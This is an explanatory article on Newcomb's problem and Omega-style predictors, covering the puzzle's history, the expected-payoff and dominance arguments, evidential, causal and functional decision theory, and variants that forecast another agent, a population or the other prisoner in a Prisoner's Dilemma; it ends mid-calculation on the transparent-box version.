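# Omega-style predictors in decision theory: what they forecast, and when their accuracy on other agents matters

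## Newcomb's problem and the predictor called Omega

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose between acts whose outcomes are uncertain. Its rival accounts agree about most ordinary choices, so philosophers compare them on invented cases where they disagree. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts what you will choose and, before you choose, uses the forecast to set what you can win. Some of the literature calls this predictor Omega. The usual reason for trusting it is its track record of correct forecasts, mostly or entirely about other people.

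In the now-standard version, you face two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"), and you keep whatever you find. The predictor made its forecast earlier. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Then it went away. You know all of this except the forecast.

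| | Forecast: one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast: two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists the conditions that usually go unstated: you care only about the money from this single round, each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last, and you have ample time to think after the contents of the boxes are fixed. Without the last condition, your thinking could causally influence the forecast, and there would be little to argue about.

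### Where the problem and the name came from

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, reports in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) that Newcomb himself would take only the opaque box, because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard the problem in 1963 from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal, at a cocktail party he called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation, and in 1969 he published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the essay that introduced it to philosophers. He returned to it in 1974 and again in his 1993 book *The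 Nature of Rationality*, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

Martin Gardner described the problem in his "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American* in July 1973. So many readers wrote in that he asked Nozick to respond to them, and Nozick's response makes up nearly all of Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. In the first 148 letters, 89 readers favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed some way of cheating.

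Nozick called the predictor "the Being" and suggested that readers imagine it as God or as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to test a theory of terrestrial psychology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, used the name Omega in his blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where the boxes are set out by "a superintelligence from another galaxy, whom we shall call Omega". The wording suggests that he chose the name for that post, though it does not rule out an earlier use. The entry for Omega on the discussion site LessWrong describes a hypothetical superintelligent being that is a perfect predictor in some problems and an almost perfect one in others. Arbital's encyclopaedia-style article *Newcomb's Problem* wrongly presents the story of the alien Omega as the original formulation, but the payoffs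 are the same in both versions.

### The predictor's record

The versions differ more in the evidence they give you for the predictor's skill. Nozick asked readers to suppose that they have "enormous confidence" in the Being, but he didn't put a number on it. He based that confidence on the Being's correct predictions of your choices in many other situations, and of many other people's choices in the situation you are about to face. The 1969 essay adds that the Being has never, so far as you know, been wrong about you, and that many of the other people are similar to you.

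The predictor's record includes forecasts of your choices in other situations and of other people's choices in this one, but no forecast of your own choice between these boxes. Nozick's readers have to combine the two kinds of evidence, and the phrase about people similar to you is meant to help them.

Most later versions keep only the predictor's record with other people. Yudkowsky's Omega has been right on 100 observed occasions, all with earlier players. Arbital's Omega has run the experiment 67 times without an error and never plays with the same person twice, so its record in the game cannot include you. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor who has been right 99% of the time on similar predictions, but does not say whose choices those were. Neal's predictor examines each participant first, but its stated accuracy may still come from how often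 it was right in past rounds, and Neal thinks that nobody should take part more than once.

So a reader of the Omega versions has to infer a probability about one person's choice from a list of successes with strangers. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, objected that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick thought that this identified the problem but didn't solve it, since the dispute is over how to work out the probabilities for a given individual.

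### Two arguments

The case for one-boxing starts from expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let R be the probability that the forecast is right given your choice, and assume for now that R is the same whichever choice you make. Suppose R is 0.9. Then:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

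On these figures one-boxing is better by $799,000. The predictor does not have to be anywhere near this good. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever

R × 1,000,000 > R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R, so the condition becomes 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers did this calculation and saw no further problem. The threshold is close to one half because the million is much larger than the thousand. If the transparent box held $500,000 instead, R would have to exceed 0.75.

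Because the threshold is low, the predictor's record with other people can matter even if you strongly doubt that it applies to you. Suppose you think R is 0.99 if the record applies and 0.5 if it does not. Your overall R then passes 0.5005 once you give the first possibility a probability of slightly more than one in a thousand. Someone who accepts the expected-payoff argument therefore needs the track record to be only a slightly better guide to their own case than no guide at all.

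The case for two-boxing does not use R. The opaque box is already full or already empty. If it is full, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets you $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing gets you $1,000 and one-boxing gets you nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 either way, so it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better in every possible state of the world. Nozick pointed out that people who accept this argument expect to get $1,000 and still think that taking both boxes is the better choice.

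One way to resist the dominance argument is to describe the two states as "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 in the first state and $0 in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000. Neither act is better in both states, so neither dominates. Many letter-writers concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that each state's probability is the same whichever act you choose. In Newcomb's problem, "the opaque box is full" fails that test because it is much more probable given that you one-box.

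Nozick had stated this position in 1969 and then rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease; T did not carry the gene. The gene also makes people tend towards a scholarly life, and the man is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball. He would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he has the gene. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father, and hence that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the choice cannot change who the man's father is. He concluded that dominance fails only when your act influences the state, not when it is merely evidence about the state. The 1969 essay therefore favoured dominance in Newcomb's problem too.

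Nozick was careful about how much the example proves. A clear case does not settle an unclear one merely by resembling it, since whatever makes the second case unclear might also be a reason to decide it differently. An obvious candidate here is that the predictor forecasts the agent's decision, which a gene does not do.

### Three decision theories

Philosophers have since turned the two arguments into general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on your doing it. In symbols, the value of an act *a* is

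V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over the possible states *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given the act, and u(*a*, *s*) is the payoff. The formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory most philosophers knew in 1969; *Preface to this edition* (2016), from Cambridge University Press, describes Nozick's essay as setting Jeffrey's theory against dominance. The sums above, with R in them, are EDT's sums. A common gloss is that you should do whatever you would be happiest to learn you had done. EDT in this standard form favours one-boxing, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that some refined versions favour two-boxing.

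Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Its formula is

U(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × u(*a*, *K*)

Each *K* is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on what you do. The important difference from EDT is that P(*K*) is not conditional on the act. Neal quotes the philosopher David Lewis insisting on this. In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever you do and that it is empty whatever you do. If *p* is your probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*.

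The two theories can agree about what a two-boxer should expect to receive. Suppose R is still 0.9 and someone is practically certain that she will two-box. She should think there is a 0.1 chance that the million is there, so both formulas value two-boxing at about $101,000. They disagree about the value of one-boxing, the act she is not going to perform. CDT values it at about $100,000, since the chance of a full box stays at 0.1. EDT values it at $900,000, since that chance is 0.9 conditional on her one-boxing.

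Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or accurately modelled. She asks which output would lead to the best outcome, whereas a CDT agent asks which physical act would. A good enough predictor has a model of her procedure, so she treats the forecast as varying with her decision, though she does not believe that she causes it. With a 99% reliable predictor, she compares one-boxing with a 99% chance that the box is full to two-boxing with a 99% chance that it is empty, and she one-boxes. EDT leads to the same choice here, but FDT differs from it in cases like that of the man and his father. The correlation there is merely statistical, and nothing models the man's decision, so an FDT agent would ignore it.

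The predictor's accuracy therefore matters differently in each theory. Under EDT, the standard problem depends on whether R is above 0.5005, regardless of where the accuracy comes from. Under FDT, the source of the accuracy also matters. Under CDT, a better predictor changes how much money you should expect to find but gives you no reason to leave the $1,000, as long as your choice doesn't affect the forecast.

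### A continuing disagreement

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which answer it is. Professional philosophers still disagree. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes a 2020 survey of philosophers with 100 questions, including one on Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,071 respondents answered that question: 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 30.8% gave some other answer. These figures total slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option. Another 714 skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with it.

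Specialists are less evenly divided. Among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one box, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post analysing the figures. Gardner's correspondents had preferred one box by more than two to one. The first group is small and the second consists of people who felt strongly enough to write to a magazine, so the contrast shows little except that familiarity with the puzzle has not produced agreement.

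Part of the disagreement is about rational choice in general, and better information about the predictor would not remove it. Another part is about the predictor itself, which the short story about two boxes leaves underspecified. Your payoff could depend on a forecast about you or about a group you belong to, and the predictor could forecast a single act or a rule you would follow in many situations. "Accurate" could mean right about most people, or right about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and success with either kind of person may or may not be evidence about you. The story also leaves open whether the forecast would still have been right had you chosen differently, whether the predictor's method matters, and whether it must be able to forecast every agent to count as a predictor. Another question is whether the winnings of earlier players who got a million dollars show that they chose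 well. All of these questions bear on when, if ever, a predictor's success or failure with other agents should change what you do.

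## Whose choice the payoff depends on

In Newcomb's problem you play two parts at once. You decide how many boxes to take, and you are also the person whose choice the predictor forecasts. To separate the two, write *a* for your act and F(*j*) for the forecast of what some agent *j* will choose. Your payoff is

u(*a*, F(*j*)) = M + T

where M is $1,000,000 if the forecast is that *j* will one-box and $0 otherwise, and T is $1,000 if you two-box and $0 otherwise. The agent *j* is the target of the forecast. In the standard problem *j* is you, but nothing in the formula requires that, and several published problems keep the boxes and the amounts while changing the target.

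### Target, data and track record

Other people can be involved without being the target. The predictor may have learned to predict by watching one group of people choose, and its track record consists of its forecasts about a group of people whose choices were later checked against them. Neither group appears in the payoff formula, and the two groups and the target need not overlap.

Neal describes a predictor that someone could build today, in which all of them are distinct. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It then needs to know how often people in each category one-box. Asking them would not work, because people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they do when the money is real. Instead, the predictor recruits a sample, deceives them into believing that they face a genuine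 Newcomb problem with a predictor of proven accuracy (perhaps by bribing others to pose as former participants), and records what they take. When its estimates of these frequencies are good enough, the real rounds begin, and the results of the early rounds become the track record that later participants hear about.

By the time you arrive, the people in the sample have influenced the forecast about you, and the early participants have influenced how far you trust it. But the predictor fills your box based only on its forecast about you. A wrong forecast about a participant last week did not reduce the money in your box. At most, it is a reason to think that the predictor might be wrong about you too.

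A 1992 experiment shows how easily people accept a track record, and why it helps to distinguish the record participants are told about from the data the experiment collects. As Neal recounts it, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky gave 40 participants several dozen questions about other games and then one Newcomb problem for small stakes. They told the participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of those who took one box had found the large prize, compared with 17% of those who took both. There was no such program, but 65% of the participants took one box.

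Shafir and Tversky afterwards looked for a rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. They found a simple one that correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people on whom they measured its accuracy.

### One number to compare

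When the target changes, the calculations become easier to follow with one extra quantity. Let D be the difference between two probabilities: the probability that the forecast for *j* is one-boxing given that you one-box, minus the same probability given that you two-box. Since the million depends only on the forecast, and two-boxing always adds $1,000, EDT's comparison is

V(one-box) − V(two-box) = $1,000,000 × D − $1,000

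EDT therefore favours one-boxing whenever D is above 0.001. In the standard problem, D is R − (1 − R), or 2R − 1, so the threshold is R > 0.5005.

For CDT, the corresponding difference is zero whoever the target is, as long as your act doesn't affect the forecast. For FDT, it is how much the probability of a one-boxing forecast would vary with the output of your decision procedure. EDT and FDT give nearly the same value when the target is you and the predictor has a good model of you, but they can diverge for other targets.

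### Another agent

Suppose the predictor's target is Ben, who faces two boxes of his own in another room. The predictor puts a million in *your* opaque box if it expects Ben to one-box. How much should you care that it is nearly always right about him?

The following calculation does not come from the published literature. It rests on these assumptions:

- The predictor is right about Ben with probability *r*, whether he one-boxes or two-boxes.
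- Ben makes the same choice as you with probability *s*, whether you one-box or two-box.
- Your choice is evidence about the forecast only through Ben's choice. If you already knew what Ben would do, learning your own choice would tell you nothing more about the forecast. In the usual phrase, Ben's choice screens off yours from the forecast.

The forecast can then match your act in two ways. Ben may agree with you and the predictor may be right about him, which has probability *rs*. Or Ben may disagree with you and the predictor may be wrong about him, and this has probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*). So

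P(the forecast matches your act) = *rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

This sum does the work that R did in the standard problem, so EDT favours one-boxing when it exceeds 0.5005. Doubling it and subtracting one gives D, and the result factorises neatly:

D = (2*r* − 1)(2*s* − 1)

EDT favours one-boxing when this product exceeds 0.001. The table works through some cases, with EDT's expected payoffs for each act.

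| *r* (right about Ben) | *s* (Ben agrees with you) | Chance that the forecast matches your act | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.598 | $598,000 | $403,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.108 | $108,000 | $893,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | $820,000 | $181,000 |

The top row is in effect the standard problem, because the target always chooses as you do. With *s* at 0.6, Ben's choice is only weak evidence of yours, and the chance of a match falls from 0.99 to 0.598. That is still far above the threshold, and one-boxing comes out $195,000 ahead. When *s* is 0.5, Ben's choice is uncorrelated with yours, so even if the predictor were infallible about Ben, the product would be zero and EDT would favour taking both boxes.

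In the last two rows, Ben usually does the opposite of what you do, so an accurate forecast of Ben is a bad sign for you if you one-box. If the predictor is also usually wrong about Ben, the two tendencies cancel, and its forecast of him is a good indicator of your choice.

Counting how often people like you and Ben choose alike can easily give the wrong value for *s*, because people can agree often even when their choices are statistically independent. Suppose that 90% of people two-box and that each person chooses independently. Two people picked at random will then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Yet Ben is just as likely to one-box if you one-box as he is if you two-box, so D is zero. EDT relies on a difference in Ben's behaviour between those two cases. The assumption that *s* is the same for both of your choices builds in such a difference whenever *s* isn't 0.5.

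When the predictor forecasts Ben's choice, its accuracy on Ben matters directly to EDT. Its accuracy on you doesn't matter, and it may never have made a forecast about you. You would want to know its record with Ben, or with people like him, and how closely your choice correlates with his.

CDT's advice is to two-box. Your choice affects neither Ben's choice nor the forecast of it.

FDT's verdict depends on why you and Ben agree. This follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's general account of "subjunctive dependence", their term for the relation between two systems that compute the same function. If two working calculators are given the same sum, you can predict each one's answer from the other's, and if the right answer were different, both displays would be different. But suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the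 one in Tokyo would still be pink. An FDT agent imagines changes only in things that depend on her procedure's output the way the calculators' answers depend on the sum.

Applied to Ben, this gives a condition much like EDT's. Let *c* be the probability that Ben runs the same decision procedure as you, and suppose that otherwise his choice does not depend on that procedure. If you are an FDT agent, the difference that matters to you is then *c*(2*r* − 1). With *r* at 0.99, you one-box if *c* is above a threshold slightly higher than one in a thousand. If your choice and Ben's match only because of a statistical link that doesn't involve a shared procedure, *c* is zero and you two-box, even if *s* is 0.9 and an EDT agent would one-box.

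Real people would be hard to sort in this way. A shared upbringing might only incline you and Ben towards the same answer, or it might have taught you both to reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output, which they call FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. This gap may do little harm when a predictor has modelled you in detail, but it leaves the verdict in doubt in Ben's case.

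### A fixed type of agent

The target can also be a kind of agent instead of a particular person. The LessWrong user drnickbone describes two such problems in the 2012 post *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's precursor to FDT, and it also favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

In one of the problems, Omega sets out the usual boxes and tells you that, before you came in, it simulated an agent running TDT facing this same problem. Omega says it put a million in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed and left the box empty if the agent two-boxed. It does not reveal which happened, but you know that it always tells the truth.

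If you run TDT, you reason that the simulated agent is working through the same problem in the same way, so your decisions must agree. You one-box and collect $1,000,000. If you run CDT, you take both boxes and collect $1,001,000, because the simulated agent one-boxed. An EDT agent also collects $1,001,000. She can reconstruct the simulated agent's reasoning and conclude that the box is full. Once she is sure of that, her own choice is no longer evidence about what is in it, so D is zero and she takes both boxes.

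The payoff rule is the same for every player. Omega never checks which theory the actual player runs, and drnickbone contrasts this with a problem called "Discrimination", in which Omega does check and leaves the box empty for anyone running TDT. A TDT player may be facing a forecast of her own reasoning, while everyone else faces a forecast of a different agent, whose choice they can work out. One commenter on the post noted that everyone except the TDT player also knows that they are not the simulated agent.

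TDT agents could lose a lot in this way. The argument still holds if the transparent box contains almost a million, in which case other players win nearly twice as much as a TDT player. In drnickbone's other problem there are ten numbered boxes, exactly one of which contains a million, and you may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in a tie. A TDT agent does best by picking a box at random with equal probabilities. Omega then breaks the ten-way tie by filling box 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of finding the money. Any other player can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and be certain of the million.

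Another commenter described a version in which Omega tosses a coin to decide which agent to simulate, a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. Omega fills the real player's box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. The simulated CDT agent two-boxes and the simulated TDT agent one-boxes, so the box is full half the time whoever is playing. A TDT player one-boxes and averages $500,000. A CDT player two-boxes and averages $501,000 (the comment gives $500,500, which seems to be a slip). The CDT player benefits from the simulated TDT agent's one-boxing, because if TDT agents two-boxed here, the box would always be empty and both kinds of player would leave with $1,000.

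It isn't obvious which agents belong to the type. In the discussion under the post, one reader imagined two TDT programs that are identical except for a comment in the code, which has no effect on how the program runs. If Omega reveals that it simulated one of them, the other can spot the difference, conclude that it is not the simulated agent, and safely two-box. A second reader replied that TDT agents should look for anything logically equivalent to themselves, not only exact copies. Programs that treat each other as different agents because of a comment might also refuse to cooperate with each other when both would gain by it.

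FDT's verdict depends on the same issue. An FDT agent should one-box if she thinks the simulated TDT agent runs her own procedure on this problem. If she thinks it runs a different procedure, she should work out what it did and two-box with everyone else. If Omega had simulated an FDT agent instead, she would be the one forgoing $1,000. Whether problems like these are fair tests of a theory is a separate dispute.

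For the other theories, the evidential link disappears because the player knows exactly how the target reasons. A player who had never heard of TDT, and could not work out what its followers do, would be back in the situation with Ben. Her choice might then be weak evidence about the simulated agent's choice, which is enough under EDT.

### A whole population

In Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts the behavior of a population rather than an individual. It estimates *q*, the proportion of the population who would one-box in this very problem. For every participant, it puts a million in the opaque box if *q* is above one half and leaves it empty if *q* is below one half. You belong to the population and don't know *q*, but you have good evidence that it is either some number R above one half or 1 − R (for example, either 80% or 20%).

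The predictor in this problem cannot tell one person from another. It is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Your own probability that the forecast matches your choice can still be R whichever choice you make, as in the standard problem.

To see why, start with how things look before you choose. Knowing nothing that favours either value of *q*, you give each a probability of one half. You also regard yourself as a typical member of the population (how you should judge that is a large question of its own). Being typical means that if the proportion of one-boxers is *q*, your probability of one-boxing is *q*. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, the probability that one-boxers are the majority given that you one-box is

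P(*q* = R | you one-box) = 0.5 × R / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

The denominator simplifies to 0.5, which is why R is all that remains. Two-boxing works in the same way. Your chance of two-boxing is R if two-boxers are the majority and 1 − R if they are not, so

P(*q* = 1 − R | you two-box) = 0.5 × R / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R

Suppose there are ten towns of 100 people each. In five of them 80 people would one-box, and in the other five only 20 would. Of the 500 one-boxers, 400 live in towns where one-boxers are the majority and the boxes are full. If you know only that you come from one of the ten towns and have just one-boxed, you should be 80% confident that your box is full.

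With R at 0.8, EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. CDT favours two-boxing for the usual reason, and Neal agrees. If the majority one-boxes, everyone finds the million, so one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. If the majority two-boxes, one-boxers leave with nothing and two-boxers with $1,000. Two-boxers therefore always end up $1,000 ahead of one-boxers in the same population, which affects what anyone can learn by comparing players' winnings.

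Neal asks what could explain the connection between your choice and the majority's in a game played with the adult population of Toronto. Perhaps the city's climate affects how people think, many residents share genes that influence their reasoning, or you and your neighbours have bought the same book. You could never list all the possible common causes or work out how each one affects people's choices. Neal counts it as an advantage of CDT that you don't have to, since two-boxing is better under every one of these explanations. A defender of EDT would say that this only repeats the dominance argument. But the example does remove a distraction, because the predictor plainly hasn't seen into you, as people can feel it has in the standard problem.

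EDT's advice in this problem is also fragile. Everyone's box has the same contents, so if you learn that one earlier participant from your population opened a full box, you know that yours is full too. Your choice is then no longer evidence about anything that matters, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Neal therefore wants a population that participants know very little about, and suggests "Canadians who have purchased a can of tomato soup in the last week".

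FDT's verdict is again an inference from the general account. It depends on whether the output of an agent's procedure could decide which choice is in the majority. If 80% of people one-box, more than 30% of the population would have to share her procedure before a change in its output could turn that majority into a minority. An FDT agent should one-box if she gives a probability above 0.001 to her procedure being common enough to change which choice is in the majority, and otherwise she should two-box. A shared climate or gene would count only if it influenced people's choices by giving them the same procedure.

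Elections have a similar structure. Neal imagines a referendum that passes only if more than half of those eligible vote "yes". You want it to pass, you care only about your own benefit, and voting takes a little time. One vote has almost no chance of changing the result, but if you see yourself as representative of other voters, your decision to vote is evidence that many of them will vote too. EDT can therefore recommend voting, while CDT recommends staying at home. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that FDT agents would form successful voting coalitions, since people who use the same decision procedure will make the same choice about whether to vote.

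Neal adds a case that should worry anyone who likes EDT's answer. You support the liberal candidate in an election, but you are conscientious, and most conscientious people support the conservative. You think that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way, and that your decision is no evidence of what people who aren't conscientious will do. Voting would therefore be evidence of a high turnout among conscientious people, most of whom will vote against your candidate. Under EDT, you should stay at home to avoid this bad news. The result depends on the whole electorate, but your choice is evidence only about conscientious people.

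CDT probably recommends staying at home as well, because voting is inconvenient. But if the inconvenience were small enough, CDT could recommend voting while EDT still recommended against it. Neal finds EDT's reasoning here bizarre, and suspects that its advice in the referendum seemed attractive only because it matched a moral intuition that people should vote.

### The other prisoner

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people choose separately whether to act selfishly. Each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that this is two copies of Newcomb's problem side by side, one for each person.

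He told the story with Newcomb's amounts. You and I are in separate rooms, and each of us may take $1,000 or leave it. If I leave my thousand, you receive a million, and if you leave yours, I receive a million. Lewis calls taking the thousand "ratting". Nothing I do affects whether I get my million. So far this is just like Newcomb's problem, and the only apparent difference is the condition for the million. Lewis starts with Newcomb's condition and alters it one step at a time:

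- I get my million if and only if someone predicts that I will not take my thousand.
- I get my million if and only if some process that could be used for prediction has an outcome that would justify predicting that I will not take my thousand.
- I get my million if and only if a replica of me, put in a replica of my situation, does not take its thousand.
- I get my million if and only if you do not take your thousand.

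After the move to a process, nobody has to form a belief about me, and a machine could release the money automatically. The process also doesn't have to finish before I choose. Lewis thinks what matters is that I can't affect the forecast. Making it early is a good way to ensure that, but two people in separate rooms can't influence each other either. The move to a replica treats simulation as the clearest case of a predictive process. A replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it could be accurate or very rough. The easiest replica of me to find is another person in the same predicament.

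This last step changes the target, because the imagined replica existed only to forecast me, while you have your own thousand to think about. Lewis claims that this makes no difference to what I should do. In the terms of the calculation about Ben, the other prisoner is a target whose actual choice replaces the forecast, so *r* is 1 and the only remaining requirement is that *s* exceed 0.5005.

Lewis reaches the same figure without assuming that *s* is equal for both choices. He averages the probability that the other prisoner matches me given that I take the thousand and the probability that he matches me given that I leave it. The average has to exceed 0.5005, or equivalently D has to exceed 0.001, so even a very imperfect replica is good enough. Lewis concludes that people who would one-box with a reliable predictor and people who would decline to rat on a partner who is enough like them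 hold one opinion "in two guises". He rejects both versions and would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were. He adds that nobody can dismiss the problem as a "goofball" case unlike real life, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are all too common.

Using an average can give strange-looking results. Neal supposes that the two choices match with probability 0.2 if I leave the thousand and 0.9 if I take it. The average is 0.55, so under EDT I should leave the thousand, even though I would then have an 80% chance of getting nothing. This makes sense in EDT's terms, because my chance of getting the million is 0.2 if I leave the thousand and only 0.1 if I take it. But Neal doubts that all self-described evidential decision theorists would leave the thousand in a Newcomb problem with those numbers. He thinks they would be more willing to do so in the corresponding Prisoner's Dilemma.

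Some philosophers deny that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. According to Neal, José Luis Bermúdez argues that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other's choice, while Newcomb's problem requires a probabilistic connection between act and forecast. Neal dismisses this as a dispute about words, because it leaves open what two actual people in such a situation ought to do. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

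Neal's own objection concerns whom the prediction is about. He imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other a million dollars. At the last minute, each discovers that she could cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Sue may be a passable replica of Alice, but she is just as good a replica of Mary or any other embezzler of the same type. If Mary had been in Alice's place, Sue's choice would have "predicted" Mary's equally well. In the standard Newcomb problem, the predictor examines you and forecasts your choice, and nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to that. Neal concludes that the dilemma is more like his impersonal problem than the standard Newcomb problem.

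This description seems right, but it weakens Lewis's position less than it might appear to. Lewis asked whether the dilemma sets the same two conceptions of rationality against each other, and Neal agrees that it does. EDT's recommendation depends only on how strongly Alice's choice indicates Sue's, not on whether Sue's choice would indicate Mary's equally well. CDT favours defecting (keeping the $1,000) in either case, and Neal thinks this is the rational choice.

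The comparison with a population shows that the more Alice knows about how people like her and Sue behave, the less evidence her own choice gives her about Sue's. Suppose all she knows about embezzlers is that she has seen *n* of them cooperate and *n* defect, and she treats her own choice as one more observation. Her probability that Sue cooperates is then (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1) if she cooperates herself and *n*/(2*n* + 1) if she defects, so D is 1/(2*n* + 1). With 20 past cases, D is about 0.048 and EDT strongly favours cooperation. With 1,000 past cases, D falls just below 0.001 and EDT favours defection.

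An FDT agent would instead consider whether both players decide by the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the version in which the players are psychological twins who know that they reason in the same way. An FDT agent cooperates there because she sees herself as determining the outcome of the reasoning that both players follow. Alice and Sue merely belong to the same population, so the FDT verdict depends on whether the chance that Sue decides by Alice's procedure is greater than about one in a thousand. Sue's being an equally good replica of Mary would not matter to an FDT agent. If all three decide by the same procedure, each one's choice depends on it in the same way, just as every working calculator gives the same answer to the same sum.

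## What the predictor forecasts about the agent

Two predictors can forecast different things about the same agent. In the standard Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts an act that the agent is about to perform. In other problems, the agent's payoff depends on what she would do in a situation that may never arise, what she intends at a given moment, or what sort of person she is in general.

| What the predictor forecasts | Standard case | What would show the forecast to be wrong |
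|---|---|---|
| The act you will perform | Newcomb's problem | You do something else |
| The act you would perform in a situation that may never arise | Transparent Newcomb, counterfactual mugging | You do something else, if the situation arises |
| An intention | The toxin puzzle | Evidence about your state of mind at the time |
| A general disposition | Parfit's original desert story | Contrary behaviour on many occasions |

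Predicting what you will do is different from predicting what you would do in other circumstances. *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* (2008) illustrates the difference with a coin toss. You may toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails, and a time traveller whom you trust tells you that all fair coins tossed today will land tails. You can expect to lose if you toss the coin. But if you decline, you can't infer from his report how it would have landed, because he has seen only the actual future, in which you never toss it. Similarly, a predictor who knows that you will take one opaque box may not know what you would have done if the box had been transparent.

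A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation you might meet. A forecast about one hypothetical situation concerns only the act the policy assigns to that situation, which you may never meet.

### Transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, you can see into both boxes before you choose. The usual rule, that the predictor supplies the million if she forecasts one-boxing, is incomplete here because your choice might depend on whether you see the million. If you would take one box when the million is there and both when it isn't, either forecast would come true. If you would do the opposite, either forecast would be false. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have the predictor supply the million if and only if she forecasts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, regardless of what you would do on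 seeing an empty box.

If you can see the million, CDT still favours taking both boxes, and so does EDT, because your choice is no evidence about contents you can already see.

An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. She compares two rules for what to do if she sees the million, using the probabilities she had before she saw it. This example assumes that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the agent would take both boxes if the million were missing.

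One-boxing on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

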